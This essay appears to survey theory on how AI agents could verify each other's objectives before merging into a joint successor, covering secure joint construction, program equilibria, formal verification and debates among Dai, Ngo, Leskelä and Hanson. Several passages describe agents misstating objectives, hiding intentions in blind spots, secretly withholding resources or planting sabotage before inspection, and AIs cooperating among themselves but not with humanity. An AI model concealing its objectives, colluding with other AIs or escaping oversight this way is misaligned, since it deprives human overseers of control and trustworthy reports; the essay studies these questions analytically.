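# The Cost of Verifying Another AI Agent's Objectives Before Merging With It

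## What it means for two agents to merge, and what each must check

Two AI agents merge when both hand their resources to a single successor whose objective combines theirs. An agent's objective is whatever its choices aim at. If that aim can be written as a function that scores every outcome, the function is called a utility function. Each agent gives up everything it controls, so each has reason to find out beforehand what the other agent, its counterpart, really pursues. Verification cost is the total an agent spends on finding this out.

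Agents that act for different people already exist in a modest form. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve goals for the people it works for, called its principals. In *Project Deal*, an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, participants told Claude what they had to sell, at what price, and how they liked to negotiate. Each then got a Claude agent that posted listings, haggled with the other agents and closed deals, and the participants later met to swap the goods. Those agents only traded, so each still served its own person afterwards, whereas a merger would leave one agent serving both people.

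### Why merge instead of trading

The case for merging goes back at least to *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a message to an early mailing list about advanced AI. Dai first considered two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they keep paying to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when people inside a firm follow their own interests instead of the owners'. Dai argued that two AIs could merge without agency costs because every part of the successor would share one objective. The original agents would need to check the successor only once, while building it. Dai thought that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a single agent.

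Conflict causes larger losses. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä counts the direct damage of fighting, the resources continually spent on arms races and other preparations for hostility, and the trades that never happen because neither side can bind itself. Once two agents merge, they no longer need to guard against each other.

Merging would also spare two agents from each maintaining their own version of whatever both need. This is a weaker reason to merge, because *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* points out that one AI could get similar savings by running many copies of itself across a large part of the economy, without a merger or an explicit utility function.

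### The successor's objective

Let U1 be the first party's utility function and U2 the second's. The successor chooses whatever maximises the expected value of

U = a·U1 + (1 − a)·U2

where a is a number between 0 and 1. The first party's bargaining share is a, and the second party's is 1 − a.

When both shares are above zero, the advantage of this form is that the successor's plan is Pareto-optimal, meaning neither party can gain without the other losing. If it weren't, some other plan would give one party more and the other no less. That plan would have a higher total, so the successor would have picked it instead.

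The converse also holds for parties with the same beliefs about the world, a result that Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, trace to the economist John Harsanyi. They prove it by plotting every plan as a point, with the first party's expected utility on one axis and the second party's on the other. The successor can randomise between plans before it starts, which fills in the straight lines between points, so the set has no dents. Every point on its outer edge then touches a straight line that has the rest of the set on one side, and the slope of that line corresponds to a value of a. So for every efficient deal, some pair of shares makes that deal a best choice for the successor.

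In Critch and Russell's worked example, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. If the successor gives Alice's utility a weight of a and Bob's a weight of 1 − a, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30a, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − a), and splitting it evenly scores 20 for any a. The successor therefore gives Alice the whole cake if a is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if a is below one third, and splits it evenly if a is in between.

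The mathematics does not determine the value of a. Critch (2017) remarks in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a successor serving only the first party is also Pareto-optimal, but no second party would agree to build it. The parties settle the share by bargaining, and neither will accept less than its fallback, which is what it would expect to get without a merger. If a fight over the cake would leave Alice and Bob with an expected 12 each, both would readily accept an even split, worth 20 to each. If Alice became strong enough to expect 22 from a fight, she would reject the even split. The successor would then have to run a lottery that gave her the whole cake with a probability of at least one in five and split it evenly otherwise, leaving Bob with an expected 16 at most. Because a better fallback leads to a better deal, Critch notes, Alice has some incentive to exaggerate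 hers.

Agreeing on a share may not be enough to settle a merger. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that gets 1 unit if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. A successor that adds the two functions will pursue whichever goal is likelier to succeed, however slightly, so the AI with the other goal will refuse to merge. To use our own numbers, suppose the successor gives paperclips weight a and staples weight 1 − a, and could achieve paperclips with probability 0.9 and staples with probability 0.8. It will then always pursue paperclips if a is above 8/17 and staples if a is below it. At exactly 8/17 the successor is indifferent, and the parties can still strike a bargain if they include a coin toss to choose the goal.

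Differing beliefs cause more trouble. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. One attempt costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3. On its own, each AI would try its combination and expect 2.7 units. A successor with the average of their beliefs would give each combination only a 45 per cent chance and expect 1.35 units from an attempt. It would leave the safe shut, so neither AI would agree to become that successor.

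Critch and Russell propose a successor that keeps the two parties' beliefs separate instead of averaging them. It uses Alice's beliefs to judge what an action does for Alice, and Bob's to judge what it does for Bob. As observations come in, it gives more priority to the party whose beliefs predicted them better. If Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, the successor can give the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right. Each then expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an even split, and no fixed split can give both of them that much. The drawback is that beliefs become part of the contract. The theorem assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs, but a counterpart could misstate its beliefs for gain, just as it could misstate its objective.

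Agents that work for people face a further obstacle. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* observes that an AI that lets a human shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that lacks this property or has it in a different form. Alice might accept a successor that gives her interests half the weight, but she might not accept one that Bob can switch off.

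### Readable code and learned weights

The formula for U assumes that U1 and U2 exist in a form that one can copy. A program written by hand may contain them in that form. For example, Dai's staple-making AI could have a line that returns 1 if staples make up 60 per cent of the accessible universe and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the programming language could read that line, paste it into the successor and multiply it by a share.

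In machine learning, by contrast, engineers write the layout of a neural network and the procedure that trains it. That procedure adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, a little at a time until the outputs score well on the training tasks. The weights determine how the finished system behaves, but nobody wrote an objective into them, and no line in the file contains one. Each weight is a number like 0.0132, which has meaning only in combination with many others. An agent could hand over the complete file, and its counterpart could copy and run it, without either being able to point to the part that specifies "staples".

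Hatta (2026) describes the same break from the perspective of free software. People used to be able to understand and change a running program through its source code. Releasing the training code for a generative AI model doesn't make this possible, because the result also depends on the weights, the training data, the random seeds and even details of the hardware and scheduling. Leskelä compares this to a problem in biology. Researchers have the complete wiring diagram of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but when she wrote, they still couldn't explain most of its functions after years of work.

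An inspector can question a trained network, watch it act and probe its internals. These methods are experiments, so their results can be wrong, but the formula requires something closer to reading the network's objectives directly.

### Four facts to establish

If the counterpart sends its program and a description of its goals, a cautious agent would still want to know whether the counterpart runs that program. The file could belong to a harmless system kept for show. The relevant evidence concerns remote attestation, in which protected hardware signs a statement about the program it is running, and cryptographic proofs that a particular computation took place. Secure joint construction, in which the two agents build the successor together while watching each other, is meant to avoid the problem. Dai judged it much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs.

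An agent can know another agent's program without knowing what objective the program pursues. Reading a hand-written utility function is nearly enough to learn the objective, but someone who has a trained network's full weights can still be far from knowing what it pursues. The most direct evidence on this gap comes from alignment audits, which search trained models for hidden or unintended objectives. Open-source game theory, the study of programs that read each other before they act, bears on how much an agent needs to learn from that reading before it can safely cooperate.

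An agent could correctly identify its counterpart's objective and still be cheated if the counterpart adopted that objective just for the negotiation. A counterpart able to rewrite itself might, shortly before the audit, take on whatever goal would earn it the largest share. Leskelä raises the related worry that an agent might make itself perfectly readable after secretly changing something in its environment, and checking for such changes would take considerable resources. Records of training and earlier behaviour are therefore relevant, as is the theory of when agents gain by reporting their goals truthfully.

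Lastly, the agent needs to know that its counterpart is handing over all its resources. Dai's definition requires each side to transfer all its information and physical assets. A counterpart that kept back a data centre, or a spare copy of itself, would receive its share of the successor's efforts while still pursuing its old objective outside the merger. Inspecting the program it surrendered would not reveal this. The nearest practical work is on rival states monitoring each other's AI computing. For that setting, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for safeguards against hidden workloads as well as records of declared ones.

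### What checking costs

Verification requires compute, among other resources. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it ran a given computation without revealing the private data involved. According to the report of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, producing one has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, although researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years.

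Checking also takes time, and a delayed gain may be worth less. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures how well agents built on large language models bargain in supply chains, and counts delay among the ways they can destroy value. The paper covers ordinary procurement, but a merger that waits on an inspection loses value in the same way, and loses more if the two sides are spending on defences in the meantime.

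Inspection also exposes secrets. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that openness meant to signal good faith conflicts with privacy and security. An agent that shows its weights to a counterpart, which may be an enemy, cannot take them back if the talks fail. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore requires a design in which the monitored side discloses only what both sides agreed on beforehand, and confidential data never leaves the building, even when encrypted.

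An agent can make itself easier to check by using fewer connections or a more modular structure, but this may make it less capable. Leskelä reports that some interpretability researchers think the loss of capability is smaller than it looks, at least for present-day prediction tasks, but doubts that their argument applies to general intelligence in a competitive setting.

These are all fees, and an agent that pays them can still be wrong about its counterpart. The residual error is the probability that a counterpart that has passed the check has misstated its objective. Suppose that one counterpart in five misstates its objective, that the check catches nine out of ten of those, and that honest agents always pass. Of every hundred counterparts, eighty honest ones and two dishonest ones pass, so the residual error is 2 in 82, or about 2.4 per cent. An expensive check can leave a larger residual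 error than a cheap one, particularly if it establishes the wrong fact. For example, a flawless proof of which program is running does not by itself show what objective a trained network pursues. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* allows for some error by setting the standard that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

### Three views

On one view, advanced AIs will be able to verify each other's objectives or design a way to avoid needing to, so they will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. They could build a successor together and watch it being made, so neither would have to trust the other's existing code.

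An opposing view holds that opacity will prevent agents from merging, because the most capable ones will be trained networks whose goals nobody can read. Building the successor openly would not help, since the agents would still lack a trustworthy statement of the objectives to put into it.

The third view, which draws on Leskelä's analysis, treats verification as one of several costs of merging. Two agents merge if the gain exceeds the total cost, including the risk that remains after checking, and the decision will differ from one pair of agents to the next.

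## The view that agents can verify each other by building a successor together

The optimistic view rests mainly on a proposal that Dai made in 2009 and has defended since. At the time, several people who studied how advanced AIs might interact assumed that the AIs could read each other's source code, and worked out what would follow. Dai instead assumed that two AIs could securely merge into one machine, and argued that this was just as plausible because the same technology would make both possible.

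### Freeman's procedure and Dai's extension

Tim Freeman had proposed that technology to solve a narrower problem. An AI called A wants to prove to another AI, B, that it runs a program S. A can send B a copy of S, but B has no way to tell whether A really runs it. In Freeman's procedure, A gets around this by agreeing to be replaced:

1. A consents to hand over to a new machine, A′, which will run S.
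2. A and B monitor the construction of A′ together, and each sees for itself that A′ will run S.
3. A shuts down and gives all its resources to A′.

B is now dealing with a machine whose program it watched being installed. Dai's extension changes only the last step, so that B also shuts down and gives its resources to A′. Both sides have then agreed on the program S, and A′ succeeds them both. Dai called the technology secure joint construction.

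The attraction is that neither side has to examine an old machine with an unknown history. B does not need to know whether A's files were authentic, as long as A no longer controls anything. But each side must be able to watch the construction closely enough to notice a doctored chip. Dai acknowledged that the proposal simply assumed the necessary technology would exist. One critic said the procedure would require substantial resources at best, and might be infeasible for AIs separated by great distances.

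Dai meant the successor to enforce agreements, as a court does, and left bargaining over terms as a separate problem. One of Dai's examples shows why enforcement matters. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9 if they fought, and that the war would cost each side a trillion dollars. Both would do better to roll a ten-sided die and let B keep its independence only if one particular face comes up. But if B wins the roll, A can invade anyway, which raises B's chance of being conquered to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B would be foolish to agree to the roll. If both countries' armies belonged to a single successor, it could roll the die and carry out the result, because no separate A would be left to invade.

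People have no close equivalent to this scheme. Parents shape their children and leave them property, but Dai pointed out that they usually hand it over as late as possible, while the AIs would hand over theirs as soon as they could.

### Making the transfer safe

Shutting down is dangerous for an agent if the other might not follow. Suppose A transfers its resources first and B then refuses. If A′ carried out a plan that served both of them, B would get half the benefit of A's resources while keeping its own.

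Dai proposes writing a condition into S. If both sides transfer, A′ carries out the cooperative plan. If B fails to transfer, A′ acts exactly as A would have, using A's resources. If A fails to transfer, A′ acts exactly as B would have. An agent that transfers is therefore no worse off than if it had stayed as it was, whatever the other side does.

Dai also sketched this as a game that a programmer could simulate. A construction service takes a program from each player and builds one machine for each distinct program. Before the game begins, each player decides whether to transfer control of its moves to the machine. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose players A and B both submit a program that cooperates if both have transferred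 control and defects otherwise. If both transfer, each gets 3. If only A transfers, the machine defects on A's behalf, so B gets at most 1. B gains nothing by submitting a different program, since the machine built from A's program would still control only A's moves and would defect.

The condition depends on the successor's ability to tell whether a transfer has happened, so it does not protect against an agent that secretly keeps something back. Some assets, such as privileges granted by third parties, may also be hard to transfer. One commenter suggested handing resources over visibly and gradually, so that neither side had much at risk at any time. Dai replied that if the condition protects every fraction of the resources, it also protects a transfer made all at once.

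Opaque agents could use much of this scheme. A could include a copy of its own weights in S, to run if B fails to transfer. A′ would then act as A would have, without anyone having to understand those weights. The cooperative plan is the difficult part, because A′ needs a combined objective to pursue if both sides transfer.

### Merging compared with reading source code

Dai conjectured that secure merging and mutual knowledge of source code make the same forms of cooperation possible. The informal argument is that AIs that knew each other's source code would probably all rewrite themselves to use the same decision procedure, which would in effect make them a single machine spread over several places. Dai preferred to think about mergers because this sets aside engineering problems that a spread-out machine would face, such as telling its own parts from impostors.

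Two commenters formalized the conjecture by building two new games from any finite two-player game. In the merger version, each player submits a joint plan, which specifies what both will do, and a fallback strategy. If the joint plans match, the players carry them out. Otherwise, each plays its fallback strategy. In the source-code version, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A stable pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

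A successful merger is easy to turn into a pair of programs. Each player submits a program that plays its part of the joint plan if the other program is the expected one, and plays the fallback strategy otherwise. Neither player gains by changing its program, because the change would trigger the other's fallback strategy, as changing the joint plan would in the merger version.

The commenters used the security level, the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does, to show that the two versions support the same outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the security level is 1, since a player who defects always gets at least that. No outcome that gives a player less than its security level can be stable in either version, because the player would switch to a submission that ignores the other side and guarantees that level. Any outcome that gives both players at least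 their security levels can be stable. Each player picks a fallback strategy that limits the other to its security level, even if carrying it out would reduce the player's own payoff, so neither gains by deviating. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, can therefore be stable, but an outcome that gives one player 0 and the other 5 cannot.

This argument depends on letting the players randomise. Suppose A and B each put down a coin, and A wins if the two sides match while B wins if they differ. Whoever chooses second, after seeing the other coin, always wins. A player who deviates from a merger is in a similar position to the one who chooses second, because the other side has already fixed its fallback strategy. If the players can toss their coins instead of choosing a side, each can secure an even chance of winning, and it no longer matters who goes first.

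The two versions then turned out to differ when agents randomise. Suppose, using our own numbers, that two agents want the same launch site. If exactly one claims it, that agent gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both claim it or neither does, each gets 0. The fairest way to avoid getting 0 is to toss a single coin to decide who claims the site, which gives each agent an expected payoff of 3. If each agent tosses its own coin instead, half the time both claim the site or neither does, so each agent's expected payoff is only 1.5.

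Programs that read each other can carry out the single toss. Both agents submit the same program, and each attaches a number, 0 or 1. The program adds the two numbers and gives the site to A if the total is even and to B if it is odd. If either agent picks its number by a fair toss, the total is equally likely to be odd or even whatever the other picks. The original merger version had no equivalent, because a joint plan listed a separate strategy for each player, and those strategies randomised independently.

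The commenters closed the gap by letting the joint plan be a lottery over combinations of moves, which a joint machine could easily run. With this correction, the two versions support exactly the same outcomes, namely all those that give each player an expected payoff of at least its security level. Dai noticed that they still differ in practice, because the trick with the two numbers works only if the agents exchange programs at the same moment. Otherwise, an agent that saw the other's number first could choose its own to win. Agents that swapped source code would need a cryptographic method to generate a random number that neither could manipulate.

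The result does not determine which stable outcome the agents will reach. In the launch site game, each agent's security level is 4/3, so a plan that always gives A the site, worth 4 to A and 2 to B, is as stable as the coin toss. The result also assumes that the payoffs are known. An agent unsure of its counterpart's objective could still check that two programs were identical, but it could not work out the counterpart's security level or which fallback strategy would deter the counterpart from deviating.

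### Combining objectives that nobody can read

Dai often illustrated the proposal with explicit utility functions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that an advanced AI's goals might be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs might not need to write them down, because each could isolate the part of its network that encodes its goals, and the successor could use both parts as they are. For every plan it considered, the successor would predict the outcome, have each part score it, and combine the two scores according to the bargaining shares.

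Dai accepted that the agents would probably still have to look inside the networks to settle the shares. One reason is that the scale of utility scores is arbitrary. Suppose A's part scores two plans 3 and 2, while B's part scores them 1 and 4. With equal shares, the plans total 2 and 3, so the successor chooses the second. If A multiplied all its scores by ten before handing them over, the totals would be 15.5 and 12, and the successor would choose the first. A would make the same choices with either set of scores, so B could not detect the change by watching A's past behaviour.

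Dai's reply assumes that a trained network has a part that scores outcomes and that this part still works after it is removed. A part trained to read one network's signals may be useless without the rest of that network. It would also have to score plans sensibly when they were unlike any the original agent had considered, since a successor with twice the resources would have new options. And B would need reason to believe that the part A handed over is the one that guides A's choices.

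Goals may be too entangled with the rest of a network for anyone to isolate them. Dai answers that if some AIs had cleanly separable goals and were nearly as intelligent as the others, they could merge, coordinate better, and outcompete the AIs that could not merge. Dai gave a more general version of this argument to the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AIs would be vastly better at coordinating than humans. Dai argued that designers, or evolution among AIs, can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did. Dai expects some of those minds to coordinate much better than humans, and expects the search to favour them because coordination is such an advantage.

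This argument would hold even if every leading AI today were opaque, because it concerns which AIs will eventually prevail. But it depends on the loss of intelligence being small compared with the gain from merging, and Dai conceded that designers might have to sacrifice coordination for something they valued more. The first AI to make its goals separable would also take the full loss of intelligence and have no partner to merge with until a second one did the same, and an opaque rival might become dominant in the meantime.

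### Agents that make themselves legible

An agent that began as an opaque network might not have to remain one. Dai has suggested that AIs with a strong reason to merge could develop ways to reveal their internals to each other on mutually acceptable terms. Leskelä considers a more drastic possibility, in which superhuman AIs redesign themselves. They might understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do, and use that understanding to replace their tangled networks with compact, deliberately designed ones. The new designs could be more efficient, and the prospect of more trade would be a further reason to adopt them. Early AIs would then be poor at making credible commitments despite their other abilities, and would become good at it after the redesign.

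This works only if compact designs exist and can compete. Leskelä warns that even a compact design might be hard to read, because agents could implement the same basic principles in many ways. She also expects agents with different histories and specialisms to have different blind spots. An agent that knew its counterpart's blind spots could hide its intentions there, even in a design that looked transparent.

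A more modest redesign would divide an agent into modules small enough to examine one at a time, but Leskelä doubts that this would be enough. In a complex world, an effective agent's reasoning in one area probably draws on its abilities in others, so an inspector could approve every module and still not know how the agent would use them together. She notes that the human brain is probably quite modular, yet its parts do not seem separable in this way.

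### Sending a representative

Agents could also get around opacity without changing themselves. This idea comes from an online discussion of a debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the hacker George Hotz, in which one participant had argued that superintelligent AIs would lie to each other and would not dare to share their code. A commenter replied that they would not have to share it. Each agent could write a separate negotiator program and send it to a closed environment, where the negotiators would examine each other and reach an agreement. The environment would reveal only the verdict, so neither agent would see the other's negotiator or the other agent's internals.

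The commenter argued that each agent would have good reason to send a negotiator that was easy to understand and faithful to the agent's goals, because other negotiators could then safely make deals with it. The agent itself would not need to be easy to understand. Even humans could use the method, although nobody can read their source code.

The other participant objected that an agent could cheat by sending a negotiator that didn't know its real goals, using it to extract the largest possible concessions, and breaking the agreement later. The commenter granted that the method works only if both sides expect each other to respect the verdict, but treated this as a separate question. Secure joint construction is one answer, because if the agents hand all their resources to a machine that carries out the verdict, they have no means left to defy it. But they still have to check that nobody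 has kept any resources back.

Leskelä discusses a similar idea from economics, strategic delegation, in which someone appoints a representative with different incentives to bargain for them. A company might make a manager responsible only for keeping it in the market, even at the expense of profits, so that rivals believe the company will fight to stay. For AIs, she suggests training a delegate for one particular negotiation while the other side observes the details of its training. The delegate would have a short, known history, unlike the agent that sent it. But if it were as complex as that agent, its internals might be just as hard to interpret. Enforcing the agreement would probably require a more capable agent, and she doubts that negotiation and enforcement could be fully separated.

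A representative written in plain code avoids internal complexity, but someone still has to give it the right goals. An agent that cannot describe its own objective in code would have to approximate it, and the deal would then serve that approximation instead of the agent's actual objective.

### The falling cost of checking code

In most versions of this view, two suspicious parties eventually have to check a piece of readable software, either a negotiator or the program that runs the successor. Until recently, formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a given property, could take experts years for a single system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took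 a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. A fuzz test can only try some inputs, whereas Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. They establish that each of 239 test programs will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux and do not rule out other kinds of bugs in the libraries.

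A week later, the security firm Zellic extended this kind of work to the much more widely used x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the behaviour of a complete x86 program running under Linux. Both projects deal with the instructions that the processor executes, not the source code. Two agents building a successor would therefore not need to trust a compiler, the software that translates source code into those instructions, which one side might have tampered with.

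The agents would not have to trust the author of a proof either. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if an unreliable AI wrote it. A could therefore write a proof that S follows the conditional-transfer rule, and B could run the checker on it without relying on A's honesty. The length of the proof would hardly matter. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries came to a billion lines, but nobody has to read them to know that they are valid.

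Keles points out that people still have to examine everything the proof assumes, including the definition of the property, the model of the machine and the proof checker. A formal proof covers every case, so a mistake in any of these can undermine the whole proof. Two agents about to merge would have to agree on all three, and each would have to look for errors that the other might have planted. Keles also objects to calling any software "formally verified" without naming the proved properties.

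The agents could state some of the successor's important properties precisely, such as that A′ carries out the cooperative plan only if both sides have transferred their resources, and that it gives each side's scores the agreed share. But if the scores come from trained networks, a proof about how A′ combines them would still hold even if A had supplied a network that did not represent its real objective.

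## The view that opaque goals will keep agents apart

Shortly after leaving OpenAI to work on a theory of how agents form coalitions, Ngo returned to the problem of unreadable goals in a 2025 online exchange with Dai. Someone in a 2023 online discussion had similar doubts, asking why anyone should expect AIs to coordinate well and comparing AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans.

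### What joint construction proves

Ngo argued that secure joint construction works only when an agent's source code contains an explicit utility function. Two agents can then write new code that combines their functions. If the code is a neural network that nobody can interpret, he said, they are left with the problem they started with. An agent watching the construction can see which network the other supplied, but not what goals that network has.

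B could instead run a copy of A's network and see what it does in various situations. But the 2023 questioner expected AIs to find this hard to do safely in a closed environment, for the same reasons that humans do. B would also learn only how the copy behaves in the situations B thought to test.

Dai gave two answers in that discussion. The first was that an AI that repeatedly improves itself will probably end up with a utility function, or some other stable and explicit statement of its values, because this would protect it from manipulation and from gradual changes in its goals. This would answer Ngo's objection only for AIs that had already gone through that process. The second was that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate a compromise between their values and build a successor around it. But A would have to tell B what it values, and B would need some way to check, so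 joint construction alone does not answer Ngo's objection. By 2025 Dai accepted that a merger could not rely on the utility functions that agents report, and that the two sides would need a way to find out the real ones.

### Deception between equals

Dai suggested using records of how each AI was trained. Dai also thought that a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at another's real objective from its knowledge of history and simulations, which would make lying a much less serious problem.

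Ngo doubted this. He argued that when two agents are equally intelligent, the intelligence devoted to deception grows in proportion to the intelligence devoted to discovering it, so making both agents smarter would not favour the one doing the checking. Dai had made a similar point in 2019, when a commenter suggested that superintelligent AIs would be superhuman cheats. Dai saw no reason to think they would be better at cheating each other than humans are, since they would also be better at detecting cheating.

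A simple formula shows how much follows from this. Let D be the effort B spends on detection and H the effort A spends on hiding, and suppose that

detection rate = D / (D + kH)

where k is the amount of detection effort needed to offset one unit of hiding effort. If D and H are equal and k is 1, B catches a false objective half the time. If both agents become a thousand times more capable, D and H grow together and the rate is still one half. But if hiding is hard and k is 1/9, the rate is 90 per cent, and if hiding is easy and k is 9, it is 10 per cent. Ngo's argument concerns D and H, and gives no value for k. Leskelä treats the relative cost of hiding and detecting intentions as a fundamental open question. Ngo gives a good reason not to expect intelligence alone to solve the problem, but checks between equals could still work well or badly.

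B could study how A behaved when it was less intelligent and worse at hiding things. But Ngo notes that if A's behaviour has since improved, B would struggle to tell whether A sincerely changed or just got better at hiding things. Leskelä adds that when stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. A long record of honest trading is therefore weak evidence that an agent would be honest in a merger, where each side hands over everything.

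Dai replied that the ability to deceive would not matter between AIs that had found a way to reveal their internals to each other. Dai recalled the strategist Thomas Schelling's example of the United States and the Soviet Union choosing not to catch some of each other's spies. If a flock of geese set off a radar warning, a spy could tell their own government that the other side was not attacking. Rivals can therefore benefit from letting each other look. But a spy can recognise preparations for an attack, whereas an agent may be unable to find its own objective among its weights, let alone show it to someone else. Dai explained why agents would want to reveal their objectives, but not how they could do so if those objectives were opaque.

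### Goals that others can read

Dai warned that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, other agents will feel pressure to become like them, perhaps before they understand their own values. Ngo's first response was that agents with explicit utility functions would not be competitive enough for this to matter much, just as purely symbolic AI, which follows rules that people write, cannot compete with deep learning. This also counts against Dai's argument that AIs with cleanly separable goals would outcompete the rest. That argument requires such AIs to be nearly as intelligent as their rivals, but so far the most capable systems have been trained networks.

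Ngo then described cases where simple goals do help. A company's aim of maximising shareholder value comes close to an explicit utility function, which makes it easier for companies to raise money and acquire one another. Royal marriages joined countries, as in the unification of Spain, by treating each country's messy interests as the simpler interests of its royal family. Ngo also imagined a small council deciding how advanced AI is used. A dictatorship could join in exchange for a seat for its dictator, but a democracy might hesitate to give its current leader so much power.

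Ngo concluded that merging is limited mainly by whether others can read an agent's goals, and less by whether the agent maximises expected utility. A neural network could maximise expected utility internally while its goals remained unreadable, and an agent with readable goals need not be a utility maximiser. His example of the second case was a risk-averse agent that maximises money, but a commenter pointed out that such an agent can be a utility maximiser, for instance if it maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. A better example is a company that would not accept the slightest extra risk of bankruptcy for any amount of profit. Anyone can understand its rule, but no utility function can represent it, because under any utility function a large enough profit would outweigh a small enough risk.

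The historical cases support Ngo's conclusion, but they also show how agents can merge despite opaque goals. Nobody could read the minds of Ferdinand of Aragon and Isabella of Castile, but their families could negotiate because everyone understood that each had a claim to a throne. Such a deal serves the royals but may not serve their countries. It can also leave much of the two countries separate. Castile and Aragon kept their own laws and parliaments for more than two centuries after the marriage in 1469.

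An agent can also refer to a complicated goal without spelling it out. One commenter noted that "keep humans alive and later give them back their resources" is a fairly simple goal, even though it refers to human wishes that nobody has written down. Similarly, an opaque agent could ask the successor to reserve a third of all resources for a copy of that agent. The other agent would not need to understand what the copy wanted, although it might worry about how the copy would use the resources. But this would divide the resources between two agents with different goals, which would defeat much of the purpose of merging.

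### Agents with less in common than people

AIs might be worse than people at trusting each other. Leskelä, crediting Ngo, notes that all humans share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted to social life. AIs trained separately, by different methods or in different conditions, might have no comparable adaptations for being understood. In 2019 Ngo also told Dai that AIs might find each other less predictable than humans do, because their goals and ways of thinking could vary much more. He added that a program that can copy itself anywhere may be hard to punish for breaking an agreement, unlike a person, who has a body and cannot easily hide from the government.

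This argument depends on how different the agents are. One reply to the 2023 question was that if AI advances very quickly, the leading AIs may be copies or close variants of one system. Each could then learn something about the others by studying itself. The questioner doubted that cooperation would be easy even with a near-copy, and expected copies to end up working for different groups of people. Two copies would still start with the same internal design.

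Language models from different companies also have much in common because they all learn from large amounts of human writing. In 2020, Leskelä expected progress to come mainly from training AIs by trial and error in large, complex environments, which would have given them less in common. Shared training text helps agents understand each other, but it does not make lies easier to spot. The argument is therefore strongest for agents with very different designs and training, and gives much less reason to expect similar agents to stay apart.

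### Arrangements made before the inspection

Leskelä's worry that an agent might secretly change something in its environment before an inspection applies even if the inspector can read the agent perfectly. For example, A could release a program that will sabotage B's former factories a year after the merger, then erase its own record of releasing it. B would find nothing suspicious in A's code or memory. Dai's procedure requires A to hand over everything it controls, but A no longer controls the program. The condition that protects an agent if its counterpart fails to transfer would not help B either, because A's transfer would be complete.

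The problem is hard to eliminate. Leskelä notes that a rule against hiding any relevant information would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs could matter. A successor with both agents' resources might discover the sabotage in time, so A would risk being caught. Dai's proposals do not answer this argument, but the argument does not depend on opaque goals, since agents with explicit utility functions would face the same danger.

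### Hanson's doubts about a single merged AI

Hanson is sceptical about AI coordination more broadly. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he argues that competition limits the harm powerful parties can do, since rival armies restrain each other and workers can leave a bad employer. He expects competition to restrain AIs too, and finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would escape it by merging into one system, a prediction he attributes to Yudkowsky. One critic responded that Yudkowsky had described twenty superintelligences with different utility functions cooperating with each other but not with humanity. They could do so without merging, so obstacles to merging would not guarantee the competition Hanson relies on.

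Hanson had earlier told Dai that even agents whose values match perfectly may coordinate poorly, because many other factors matter. This puzzled Dai, since most real coordination costs seemed to come from differences in values. Another commenter suggested that both sides must also know that their values match, that the other is willing to cooperate, and what they would gain. Opacity makes it hard to know that values match, so two agents with identical objectives might remain separate because neither could verify the other's.

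Agents with opaque goals would not necessarily fight. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also by Hanson, points out that people have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers. The parties need only be similar enough to use these methods. If the methods work for AIs, agents that cannot read each other's goals can rely on them instead of merging, and so have less to gain from a merger. Dai thought that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, but Ngo objects that AIs with opaque goals may be unable to merge.

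### Keeping some power

Ngo expects agents that cannot read each other's goals to form coalitions in which each keeps some power. A commenter objected that two AIs would not settle for an arrangement if another would make both better off, and that they would instead build a successor that maximises a combination of their utility functions.

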